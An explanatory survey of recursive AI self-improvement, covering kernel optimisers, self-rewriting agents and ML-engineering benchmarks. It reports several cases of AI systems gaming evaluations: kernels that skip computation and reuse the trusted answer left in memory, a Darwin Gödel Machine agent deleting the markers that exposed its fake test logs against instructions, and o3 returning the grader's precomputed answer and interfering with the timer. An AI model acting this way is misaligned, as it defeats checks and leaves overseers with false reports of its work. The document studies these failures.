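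Even so, there is a good argument for calling this an early loop. AlphaEvolve does better with larger language models, unlike its predecessor, FunSearch. A better Gemini should therefore make a better AlphaEvolve, which can make the next Gemini cheaper to train. Once someone has written an evaluator for a kernel, they can rerun it with each new model with little extra effort, and the engineers who once spent months on tuning can work on something else. Novikov and colleagues also suggest training the next base models to reproduce what AlphaEvolve achieves through long searches. This second link could be much stronger, because it would improve the models' abilities as well as the speed of training them. The 1% also came from Gemini 2.0 models, so current models may find more.

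The argument for calling this optimization is that AlphaEvolve's search worked the same way before and after the kernel got faster. Srikanth and colleagues make the same point about such systems as a class, which improve the efficiency of what they produce but leave the research process unchanged. Training a Gemini model in 1% less time produces the same model and saves about a day on a three-month run. The next version of AlphaEvolve might arrive a day earlier, or its model might train on 1% more data, but neither would noticeably change what AlphaEvolve could discover.

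Google's published results better support the second argument. Every step in the loop exists, but the step from faster training to a better optimizer is very weak. If RSI requires both an AI-building target and carry-over, AlphaEvolve meets the first condition, but nobody has shown that it meets the second. Training later models on AlphaEvolve's discoveries could change that, so measuring the effect of that training would be more useful than reporting more kernel speedups.

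### When the speedup is not real

A search of this kind keeps whatever scores well, so code that exploits a flaw in the evaluator can look like a discovery. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent system that writes kernels in CUDA, the language for programming Nvidia's chips. In its report, which Novikov and colleagues cite among earlier work on AI-written kernels, the company claimed that these kernels often ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard operations in PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks.

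Outside programmers soon tried the kernels and found that some of the most impressive ones did not work. One that appeared to be about 150 times faster than the original was about three times slower once it did the whole calculation. The fault was partly in how the test handled memory. It ran the trusted PyTorch version first, then the new kernel, and compared the two answers. The new kernel could receive the same block of memory that had just held the trusted answer. If it left some or all of that memory untouched, the old answer was still there, and the test accepted it as the kernel's own work. A kernel could therefore pass the test while skipping some or all of the calculation, which made it look much faster.

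Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited the memory flaw and other weaknesses in the benchmark tasks, and said it would strengthen the tests and revise its claims. The exploit could arise without anyone intending it, because a kernel that skipped the computation scored better than one that did it, so the search kept the higher-scoring kernel and built on it.

Reward hacking of this kind has not gone away. Srikanth and colleagues measured it on kernel-engineering tasks and found a rate of 55% for the agent they started with, 39% for an agent that engineers had developed over two years, and 32% by the end of a run in which the system rewrote its own agent. Better agents hacked less, but a rate of about one in three is too high to accept a reported speedup without a separate check.

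Google's results are less exposed to this problem than Sakana's were. A bad tile size makes a kernel slow but doesn't change its answer, and the data-centre formula only ranks machines that can already run the job. For the attention code, where AlphaEvolve could have broken the calculation, human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Google also confirmed the 0.7% saving by measuring it across its data centres after deployment. These are the company's own measurements, but a gain that persists in daily operation is much harder to fake than a benchmark score.

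### Meta's kernels for ranking advertisements

Meta reports larger kernel speedups than Google, but mostly for models that choose which advertisements to show and play no part in building AI. Meta often runs more than 1,500 of these models at once, on chips from Nvidia and AMD as well as its own. A kernel written for one kind of chip usually needs a complete rewrite for another, and each version takes an expert two to eight weeks, according to *KernelEvolve* (2025), by a team at Meta.

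The team's system, also called KernelEvolve, searches through candidate kernels and tests each one for correctness and speed. It also looks up documentation about Meta's own chips, because language models' training data doesn't cover them. The team tested 160 standard operations on three kinds of hardware, and the system produced correct kernels for all 480 combinations. Development time fell from weeks to hours, and the kernels ran up to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions. However, general-purpose PyTorch code is probably easier to beat than the expert-written rule that was AlphaEvolve's baseline at Google.

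The gains for whole models are smaller. daily.dev's *KernelEvolve*, a summary of Meta's account, reports over 60% more throughput when serving one advertising model on Nvidia chips and over 25% more when training on Meta's chips. A 25% rise in throughput shortens training by a fifth (1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2), which is still far more than the 1% for Gemini.

Some of the benefit doesn't fit the formula because it depends on whether a kernel exists rather than how fast it runs. An advertising model has to convert raw data using more than 200 small operations before it can rank anything. If a new chip has no kernel for even one of these, Meta may have to run that step on separate machines. In one case, splitting the work raised the 99th-percentile delay from 61 to 97 milliseconds. A missing kernel can also delay a model's launch, so an agent that writes the missing kernels can make a new chip usable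 months earlier.

None of this makes the language model behind KernelEvolve better at writing kernels. It may free some chips and earn Meta money to spend on AI research, but most profitable software does the same. Meta could easily change the target, though. *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes the system as applicable to a range of models beyond advertising. If Meta used it to speed up the training of its own language models, and those models then wrote KernelEvolve's kernels, Meta would be in much the same position as Google with AlphaEvolve.

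KernelEvolve is also part of a wider agent that automates more of the research process than AlphaEvolve does. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes how this agent generates hypotheses, starts training runs, fixes failures and continues for days or weeks, while people oversee the key strategic decisions. But Meta uses it on models that contribute less to AI development, which shows that a company can automate much of its machine-learning research without getting much closer to self-improvement.

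### OpenAI's models and the circuits inside chips

Changes to a chip take longer to produce gains than changes to a kernel, but they benefit every program that runs on the chip. OpenAI used its own models to help design Jalapeño, its first AI chip, which it developed with the chipmaker Broadcom. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that its models' proposed changes had reduced the area of the basic logic cells by about 13% in the chip's vector unit, which handles parallel calculations, and by 10% in its matrix unit. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two.

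OpenAI's models have also rewritten circuits for the chipmaker AMD. In parts of AMD's upcoming flagship graphics processor, the new circuits scored up to 14% better on a combined measure of power, performance and area than designs that engineers had already heavily optimized. The models used standard chip-design software from Synopsys to verify that each new circuit behaved like the old one. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing, which is better evidence than a benchmark score, though OpenAI chose which results to publish.

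Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* cautions that the area savings on Jalapeño apply to single blocks of logic, not the whole chip, and that AMD's 14% does not mean a 14% faster graphics processor. The same reasoning applied to the Gemini kernel. If the vector unit's logic cells took up 10% of the chip and the matrix unit's took up 30%, the savings would be 1.3% and 3% of the whole chip, or 4.3% in total. OpenAI doesn't give the actual shares. Memory also takes up a lot of the area of a modern AI chip, and these changes would not shrink it.

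The models seem to have sped up the design work rather than found things that people could not. In October 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's experts had confirmed that the models' early savings were possible but would have needed about a month to find them by hand (Exame, *IA da OpenAI encurta semanas de trabalho humano para horas*). OpenAI later made a similar claim about AMD, citing roughly a year of progress in under five months.

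OpenAI (2026) announced in June that its Jalapeño chip had gone from design to production in nine months. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, the company's head of hardware, says earlier chips took 18 months to two years. Ho also credits a very talented team and repeatedly stresses the importance of engineers who guide the models, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from AI. The whole project took just under two years from concept to unveiling. Even if the models had reduced those nine months to zero, roughly a year of other work would have remained.

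OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip to run finished models and still depends heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers for chips to train new ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Jalapeño could still help with development, because reinforcement learning and research agents both involve running models on a large scale. AMD's graphics processors are more directly useful for development, since developers can train models on them.

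OpenAI measured one half of carry-over, whether a better model designs better circuits. It gave successive models the designs of two small open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, and asked them to make each core execute more instructions per second. A design scored zero if it failed a correctness check or took up more than 16 times the original area. Otherwise, its score was the average number of instructions it completed per clock cycle, on programs the models had not seen, multiplied by its estimated clock speed. OpenAI scaled the scores so that the best design found for each core scored 1.0.

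With a budget of roughly 112,000 tokens per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both cores, and GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. All five models OpenAI tested scored higher when they designed a core from written requirements instead of improving an existing one. OpenAI suggests that part of this gain came from the models leaving out features of the original cores that the test didn't reward, such as performance counters. The test also estimates clock speed before the physical layout is done, so it leaves out much of what makes a production chip difficult to design.

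OpenAI has no comparable result for the other half of carry-over, whether the better circuits lead to better models. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, OpenAI expected only small deployments of Jalapeño around the end of 2026 and a broader rollout in 2027. The models that helped design the chip therefore had to run on other companies' hardware.

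## Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve works on programs that people choose, but researchers have also built agents that rewrite their own code, which is closer to the old idea of a machine that redesigns itself. These agents now score higher on programming and research tasks than their original versions did, sometimes much higher. The gains would carry over to self-improvement if the agents had also become better at building agents.

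### An improver that takes itself as input

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), Eric Zelikman and colleagues start from a short program that they call an improver. Its inputs are some code that solves a problem, a function that scores such code, and access to a language model. It asks the model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also code, so it can work on itself. If L is the model and û the scoring function, each round produces

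I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L),

which means that the previous improver searches for its own replacement. Here û scores an improver by how well it improves solutions to ordinary problems. The team's intuition was that an improver that does this well would also be good at improving itself.

With GPT-4 as the fixed model, the average score rose over a few rounds. The model generated well-known search methods, such as genetic algorithms. The improved improver outperformed the original on problems not used for selection. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the same procedure made the improver worse.

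STOP scores a program by how well it improves other programs, which is the ability that carry-over depends on. But the problems were small puzzles, and a score can rise over several rounds for either of two reasons. Later improvers may be better at finding replacements, or the original might have found the same search methods with as many tries. Zelikman and colleagues did not call the result full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed.

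### An archive of coding agents

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a whole coding agent. The first agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

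After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of fixes to real Python projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38% on the 50 tasks the search used for selection, so about seven points of its apparent gain came from luck or from fitting those tasks. The SWE-bench score may also be somewhat too high because it comes from tasks used for selection.

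The best agents' new features were sensible engineering, such as editing a few lines instead of a whole file, or making several attempts at a task and having a model choose among them. The archive mattered because progress was uneven. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, but their descendants later beat every earlier agent. A system that always built on its latest version did worse.

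Zhang and colleagues also ran a control in which the original agent, rather than its improved successors, wrote every modification. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that the improved agents were better at modifying agents as well as at solving tasks. This result is the best evidence for carry-over in the three main systems, though each SWE-bench run took about two weeks and the comparison used the same tasks that guided the search.

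Zhang and colleagues also treat a higher coding score as a sign of greater ability to self-improve, because rewriting an agent is a coding task. The later Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), instead selects agents by the success of their whole line of descendants, a measure called clade-level metaproductivity. Its developers found that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. If they are right, a rising benchmark score is weak evidence that coding gains carry over to self-improvement.

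In another experiment, Zhang's team used the system on a safety problem. The agents sometimes wrote fake logs of tests they had not run. To detect this, the researchers checked the output for markers that the tools leave when they run. Sakana AI, which took part in the work, reported that one agent removed the code that produced these markers, despite instructions not to. The agent then passed the check without solving the underlying problem. The researchers found the edit because the archive records every change. If nobody had kept or read that record, the system would have kept the altered agent as an improvement.

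Chen and colleagues find in their survey that self-improvement has worked best where a reliable outside check exists, such as a proof checker or a program's tests, and worst where a model judges its own work.

### Eight days of rewriting a research agent

In AIDE², a system from Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI, an outer agent rewrites an inner agent. The outer agent can read all earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades. Each grade is an average of scores on hidden data. Every version gets the same dollar budget for its test tasks, so it cannot raise its grade by spending more. The tasks include training models, solving optimization puzzles and improving other agents' scaffolds. Improving scaffolds is close to the ability that carry-over requires, but the grade averages scores for it with those for the other tasks.

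In the main run, which lasted eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, between steps 2 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the graded versions that were rejected had beaten the current best on the visible scores, so a system without hidden data could have accepted many false gains.

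Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection. AIDE47 and AIDE85 are the versions accepted at steps 47 and 85.

| Benchmark | Original agent | AIDE47 | AIDE85 | Weco's engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
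| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

AIDE85's gains over the original agent are convincing, especially on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. Its lead over the engineered agent is less clear. On FML-Bench and MLE-Bench, the lead is small enough to be noise. On ALE-Bench it is large, but the engineered agent was an easy baseline there because it did no better than the stripped-down agent that the run started from.

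AIDE85 differs from the original mainly in how it searches and what it includes in its prompts. The original always refined its best solution so far. AIDE85 divides its effort among five strategies, such as aggressive rewriting or careful tuning, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution. It also replaces the full history in its prompts with a short summary. This makes the prompts between 7 and about 50 times smaller, depending on the benchmark, and leaves more of the budget for further attempts. But some of the new code does nothing useful. For example, one rule for avoiding lucky high scores never changed the agent's choice of solution in the held-out runs. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which parts produce the gains, and code of this kind could become harder to improve with every round.

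The fall in reward hacking from 55% to 32% comes from 38 tests of kernels inside real training programs. A kernel counted as a hack if it looked faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of its speedup in the training program. The original agent produced 21 hacks, AIDE85 produced 12, and the human-engineered agent produced 15. AIDE85's improvement on the original is fairly large, but a difference of three cases is too small to show that it hacks less often than the human-engineered agent.

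Weco has proposed four levels of recursive self-improvement, quoted in icompaas' *RSI Lab*. At level 0, "delegation", a system runs its own improvement loop but progresses more slowly than people would. At level 1, "net positive", it improves itself more efficiently than people improve it by hand. At level 2, "ignition", each improved version is better at making improvements than the last. At level 3, "inflection", gains grow even when the effort stays fixed. Weco claims level 1 for AIDE² and says the Darwin Gödel Machine is probably at level 0. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco does not claim level 2 and does not think the current system is near an intelligence explosion.

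The claim to level 1 depends on comparing eight days of automated rewriting with two years of engineers' work. This comparison is difficult because the engineers were building a product that had to meet other needs, and for most of that time they did not have a model as good as Claude Opus 4.7, which did the rewriting. The ladder also combines two separate questions, since level 1 compares a system with people and level 2 compares it with its own earlier versions. A system could have strong carry-over but still be slower than a good engineering team, and Weco's scheme would leave it at level 0.

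The eight-day AIDE² run could not show carry-over, because Weco's engineered agent, not an improved version, wrote every rewrite. Accepted versions also didn't arrive any faster as the run went on.

### What fixed weights rule out

STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² all leave the model's weights alone, so their gains come entirely from the scaffold. A small calculation shows how a scaffold can help and where the help runs out. Suppose a model solves a task on 20% of its attempts. A scaffold that makes five independent attempts and can always recognize a correct answer succeeds with probability

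1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%,

and ten attempts raise this to 89%. If the model never solves the task, more attempts don't help.

A scaffold can raise this ceiling by splitting a hard task into steps that the model can manage, or by saving what it learns for later. It is also ordinary code, so in theory it can compute anything. But the model has to come up with the scaffold, and STOP got worse when its model was too weak to do so. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits their system.

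A good scaffold can carry over to a new model, but how much it helps depends on how well that model can use it. Without further changes, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19% for the original agent using the same model. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23% to 33%.

AIDE² gives mixed evidence on how much scaffolds matter compared with models. With a larger budget on ALE-Bench, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 inside AIDE85, while Anthropic's much more expensive Fable 5 scored 1796 inside the original scaffold. This was partly because the original scaffold sometimes overfilled the model's context window, which cut short 48 runs at this budget. On MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did about equally well in both scaffolds. Better models may need less help with some kinds of work, in which case scaffold improvements would lose value as models improve.

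### Closing the loop through training

Zhang and colleagues say that agents like theirs could eventually rewrite their own training programs and produce new models, but they left this for later because training is expensive. Simpler loops that update a model's weights already exist, and Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of the field, describes two early ones. In STaR, from 2022, a model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats. In SPIN, from 2024, the current model learns to tell human-written answers from those of its previous version.

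SPIN's gains shrank quickly. Over four rounds, a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on a group of benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, with more than half of the gain in the first round. This is expected from SPIN's design, because the model has little left to learn from the human answers once its own resemble them. The model got better at answering questions, but nothing in the loop made it better at designing training.

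SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT published in 2025, comes closer to carry-over. The model reads a passage, writes notes on it and trains on the notes. Reinforcement learning then rewards the notes that most help the retrained model answer questions about the passage from memory. After two rounds, the model answered 47% of questions correctly, compared with about 40% when it trained on notes it had written before the reinforcement learning. It had become better at one step in its own training, but the skill was narrow, two rounds are too few to show a trend, and training on new passages tended to erase what the model had learned from earlier ones.

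Agents can also run the whole training process for another model. Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026), a news digest, lists an automated research loop that trained a model with 14 billion weights to near the best human result on an Nvidia reasoning challenge. If this brief second-hand account is right, an agent can train a good model. For the improvement to carry over, the new model would have to take over the loop and run it better than the agent did.

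### The objection that these loops are old

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist who works on evolutionary algorithms, objects that loops of this kind are decades old. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO supports his point. In 1981 it helped to design a fleet that won a national tournament in a space-battle game, and it won again the next year under changed rules. According to Huxiu, EURISKO could write and revise its own problem-solving rules, including the rules for making rules. It also had a reward-hacking problem, in which one rule earned a very high rating by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something useful.

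The usual reply to the claim that nothing is new is a good one: language models have greatly widened what such a loop can change. Older programs mostly recombined parts that people had designed for a particular problem. A language model can read an error log, guess what went wrong and write a new memory system. AIDE85's changes helped with weather forecasting, which the search had never included. But a more general loop can still level off, as EURISKO did, and the weather result doesn't show whether the next version will be easier to find.

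### The experiment that would show carry-over

A direct test would take an original agent, A₀, and its improved version, A₁, and have each of them improve a third agent that neither has worked on before. Both would use the same model and the same budget. The experimenters would then score the resulting agents on hidden tasks. If G(A) is the average gain in the third agent's score when agent A does the improving, carry-over means that

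G(A₁) > G(A₀).

The experimenters would repeat the test with A₂, A₃ and later generations to see whether G keeps rising. Each comparison needs many runs because one lucky rewrite can affect all the later ones.

The third agent matters because A₀ and A₁ would start from different code if each improved itself. A₁ may have few obvious faults left to fix, so it could look like a worse improver than A₀ even if it is a better one. Hidden tasks guard against reward hacking, and holding the model fixed rules out a newer model as the cause of any difference.

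Researchers have run parts of this experiment. STOP scored improvers on how well they improved other programs, but not other agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine included a control that compared improved modifiers with the original one, but the agents were rewriting members of their own lineage and were scored on the same tasks used to select them.

In 2026, Jenny Zhang and other colleagues developed HyperAgents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. It lets an agent edit the procedure that produces the edits, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes, whereas the earlier system used a fixed method for choosing parents and managing the archive. Zhang's team reports that improvements to this procedure transfer to new kinds of tasks and accumulate across runs. This is the most direct published claim that improvements carry over, and it deserves independent replication with equal budgets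 and many repeated runs.

OpenAI's internal self-improvement index includes tasks such as helping to improve another model. Huxiu reports that the score rose from 41.7% for GPT-5.5 to 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or how it weights them, so the rise could come mostly from ordinary engineering tasks. People also directed the development of both models, so the scores do not compare generations in a self-improving loop.

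Srikanth and colleagues came closest to the full design with what they call an ignition test. Two outer agents, AIDE47 and Weco's engineered agent, each had three runs of 50 steps to improve AIDE47's code. The average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 when AIDE47 made the improvements and 0.782 when the engineered agent did. AIDE47 got close to its final level after about 20 steps, and the engineered agent after about 40. That would be a large gain in speed if more runs confirmed it, but the researchers consider three runs per agent too few to draw a conclusion. Both averages were close to the 0.778 of the original eight-day run, which may mean that these tasks leave little room for improvement with Gemini 3 Flash.

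The test also does not quite match the carry-over question, because it compared AIDE47's ability to improve agents with that of an agent engineers had spent two years developing. AIDE47 could fail this demanding test and still be far better at improving agents than the original agent it was developed from. To find out, Weco would need to run the original agent in the outer loop too. At the pace of the eight-day run, each additional 50-step run would take about four days.

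## What machine-learning engineering benchmarks measure

Weco's ignition test was unusual because it measured whether an agent had become better at improving agents. Most benchmarks measure only how well a model does machine-learning engineering tasks that people have chosen for it. Scores have risen so fast since 2024 that developers have had to replace some of the tests. Companies now cite the results as evidence about recursive self-improvement.

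### Kaggle competitions and MLE-bench

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tests whether agents can do the work of an ordinary machine-learning engineer. It uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. In one competition, entrants write a program that recognizes whale calls in underwater recordings. The agent gets the competition's description and data, has 24 hours to train any models it chooses, and submits a file of predictions. A grading program scores the file and compares the result with the scores of the people who entered the original competition.

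An agent wins a medal if its score would have earned one on the human leaderboard. Kaggle's thresholds depend on the number of teams. Bronze goes to the top 10% in a competition with 1,000 teams or more, but to the top 40% in one with fewer than 100. The best combination Chan and colleagues tried, OpenAI's o1-preview inside Weco's earlier agent AIDE, won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions.

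That figure reflects both the model and its scaffold. The older GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of the competitions with the AIDE scaffold but in only 0.8% with another open-source scaffold. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also found dramatic differences between scaffolds and concludes that a better scaffold alone doesn't give a model transferable engineering skills.

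MLE-bench medals also give only a loose comparison between agents and people. The benchmark splits the data into new training and test sets (*AutoMLGen*, 2025), so agents and people did not face exactly the same test. Agents could also use methods published after a competition had closed. The competitions vary widely in difficulty. According to *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), a person could solve one of the easiest in under two hours but would need more than ten for one of the hardest. Many later papers report results only for the 22 easiest, known as MLE-bench Lite, because the full set is expensive to run.

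*FML-bench* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that MLE-bench rewards managing data, organizing experiments and formatting submissions, which may shift attention away from understanding machine learning. This matters less for the present question because engineers at AI companies also spend much of their day on such chores. The bigger gap is that the models agents build for MLE-bench, such as a whale detector, play no part in building the next language model. A medal therefore shows only that an agent has skills AI developers use.

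OpenAI has since replaced much of the benchmark. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, describes MLE-Bench Revised, which has 72 problems. It keeps the most informative of the original competitions and replaces those where models already scored near the top with problems from 2025 and 2026. Agents can now submit up to three times and see their score on the hidden data before they finish.

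OpenAI also changed the scoring. It first runs a more compute-intensive search to produce a range of good solutions to each problem, then ranks an ordinary attempt by its percentile among them. The new scores therefore can't be compared with the 16.9% from 2024, and they no longer measure how an agent would do against people. OpenAI considers the revised set more informative than the original but closer to saturation.

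### Research engineers and RE-Bench

METR built RE-Bench, also released in late 2024, to compare agents directly with people who do AI research. It has seven environments, and the goal in a typical one is to reduce prediction error or running time, as *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) explains. One task is to write a fast kernel, and another is to make a training script finish sooner without changing its result. Unlike a Kaggle medal, success on these tasks would directly help someone building a language model.

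METR supplied working code to start from and wrote its own strong solution to each task. It then converted every result to a common scale:

(score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score).

An attempt that makes no improvement scores 0, and one that matches METR's solution scores 1. Suppose a script initially takes 100 seconds to run and METR's version takes 20. If the task counts seconds directly, a version that takes 40 seconds scores (100 − 40)/(100 − 20) = 0.75. Scores can exceed 1 because METR's solution is good but not optimal.

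Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, and 24% of these attempts matched or beat METR's solution. With a total of two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32-hour scores, for both people and agents, are the best results from several separate attempts that add up to 32 hours.

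The pattern probably arose because agents could write and test solutions more than ten times faster than people, while the experts spent a good part of their first two hours getting to know the task. Agents soon ran out of ideas that worked, but the experts kept improving. METR tested o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the finding may not describe current models.

METR later added the seven environments to the larger set of tasks it uses to estimate how long a job AI can complete. The environments also proved easy to cheat on. In 2025 METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 attempts by OpenAI's o3 model on RE-Bench tasks, or about 30%, against under 1% on its other software tasks. METR attributed the difference to the fact that the model could see the whole scoring program in RE-Bench. In one case, instead of doing the computation, o3 wrote a kernel that found the correct answer the grader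 had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timer.

### Speeding up a small training run

Anthropic's test of how much Claude can speed up training code is similar in design to RE-Bench's training-script task. Claude's speedup rose from about 3× to about 52× within a year. A skilled person reaches only 4× in a working day, so on this kind of task people no longer overtake the AI when they have more time. According to Anthropic's system cards, the code trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, without the AI chips used in real training. Press reports often omit this context. For example, Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* states that Claude can accelerate training code by about 52×, but doesn't mention that the model was small or that the starting code was slow.

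OpenAI runs a similar test called NanoGPT, in which the agent gets one of Nvidia's H100 chips and has to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as it can. The score is the share of the original training time that the agent removes:

score = (t₀ − t) / t₀,

where t₀ is the time the supplied code takes and t is the time the agent's version takes. Slower versions count as 0. The best human solution scores 72.38%. Since the speedup is t₀/t, or 1/(1 − score), this works out to 1/0.2762, or about 3.6×.

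The choice of scale greatly affects how large progress looks. On OpenAI's scale, Anthropic's 3× would be a score of 67% and its 52× a score of 98%. The same improvement would appear as a 17-fold increase on a chart of speedups and a 31-point rise on a chart of OpenAI's scores. Near the top of OpenAI's scale, a small rise in score represents a large gain in speed. Going from 90% to 95%, for example, doubles the training speed. Converting the scores doesn't make the two companies' models comparable, because they started from different code on different hardware.

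OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better on NanoGPT than GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out two months earlier, but cautioned that the result doesn't demonstrate an ability to design and operate frontier pretraining runs. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), thezvi calls the latest rise in the NanoGPT score a "huge jump" and takes it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from not very helpful to very helpful on a task once it is good enough.

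The best-known test of this kind outside the large companies is autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent edits a training script, trains a tiny model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if one measure of accuracy improves. According to bhavsarpratik's *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the agent kept about 20 of roughly 700 edits, which together cut the time needed to reach the performance of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by 11%. The edits also helped a model with twice as many layers. Most benchmarks don't include even a small check like this on whether gains transfer to larger models.

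Machine Heart reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to automate AI research, has released a system that set records on a version of this task, a public contest to train NanoGPT quickly, and a third benchmark, SOL-ExecBench. A record on a training task is worth more than a Kaggle medal in that anyone can copy the faster recipe, so the agent has made a contribution to AI development, even if a small one.

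### OpenAI's self-improvement tests

NanoGPT and MLE-Bench Revised belong to a set of five tests that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The set replaced older tests that were no longer useful. Models were close to the top score on one, and another turned out to contain problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places no GPT-5.6 model at the company's "High" level for self-improvement.

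The test closest to daily research work uses 41 real bugs from experiments at OpenAI that each took experienced researchers hours or days to resolve. The model gets the failed experiment's code and logs and has to identify the cause. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI chose debugging partly because it expects the skill to improve early. Finding a bug means searching through a lot of information, which agents do well, and requires no new infrastructure.

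These tasks are better than most because they come from real research and nobody designed them to be easy to grade. But they leave out an important part of the job, because the model is told that the experiment failed, whereas researchers often have to notice for themselves that a plausible result is wrong. Six related tasks partly test this by having the model rediscover misaligned behaviour or a faulty training environment from a real experiment without being told what to look for.

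In another test, KernelGen 1P, a model must write fast kernels for OpenAI's own chips. Little public code exists for this hardware, so the model can rely less on examples from its training and has to work out the constraints from the reference material. OpenAI disallows shortcuts such as moving the calculation to the host computer or faking the benchmark.

PostTrainBench Lite comes closest to building a model. The agent gets a small pretrained model, one H100 and five hours. It can find or make training data and choose any training method, with the aim of raising the model's score on a benchmark of mathematics, programming or tool use. OpenAI computes

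reward = (S − S_base) / (S_instruct − S_base),

where S is the score of the agent's model, S_base that of the model it started from, and S_instruct that of the finished assistant which the model's own developer released. If the original model scores 20%, the developer's version 60% and the agent's version 30%, the reward is 0.25.

OpenAI caps the reward at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for beating the developer's version. This cap mattered little when researchers published the full benchmark in March 2026, because the best agent's models averaged 23.2% on the target benchmarks, while the developers' versions averaged 51.1%. Agents did beat the developer's version in one narrow case, the use of software tools, where an answer is clearly right or wrong. But the developers were building general-purpose assistants, while the agent only had to raise one score, so even in this case they were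 not doing the same task.

For GPT-6.2, OpenAI divided the five tests into an "Initial Stage" (debugging and kernels) and a "Secondary Stage" (the other three). It rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. thezvi doubts that the five tests give a full picture but thinks they are good enough when combined with what OpenAI learns from using the model internally. thezvi also thinks OpenAI should say more about why some scores fell. The text changed on launch day, from wording that thezvi paraphrases as "this is coming" to "this might someday happen".

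### Two indexes with the same name

OpenAI also combines scores on tasks like these into what it calls an RSI Index, which rose 16 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The index averages scores on debugging, kernels, training recipes, experiments and improving another model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a real case of one model improving another. A researcher gave Sol a loosely worded request to post-train Luna, a smaller model in the same family, and Sol found the configurations, picked the chips, started the run and checked that it worked.

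This sounded like an AI building another AI, and one OpenAI researcher said that day that the automated researcher was "pretty close". Jason Liu, also at OpenAI, later explained that most of the training recipe already existed from Sol's own post-training, and Sol had to adapt it to a smaller model and run it. He estimated that this would otherwise have taken two senior researchers about two extra weeks. That is a considerable saving, but it came from engineering with a recipe that people had already worked out. A score averaged over five kinds of task can't show whether a model got better at inventing recipes or at adapting them, because either improvement raises it by the same amount.

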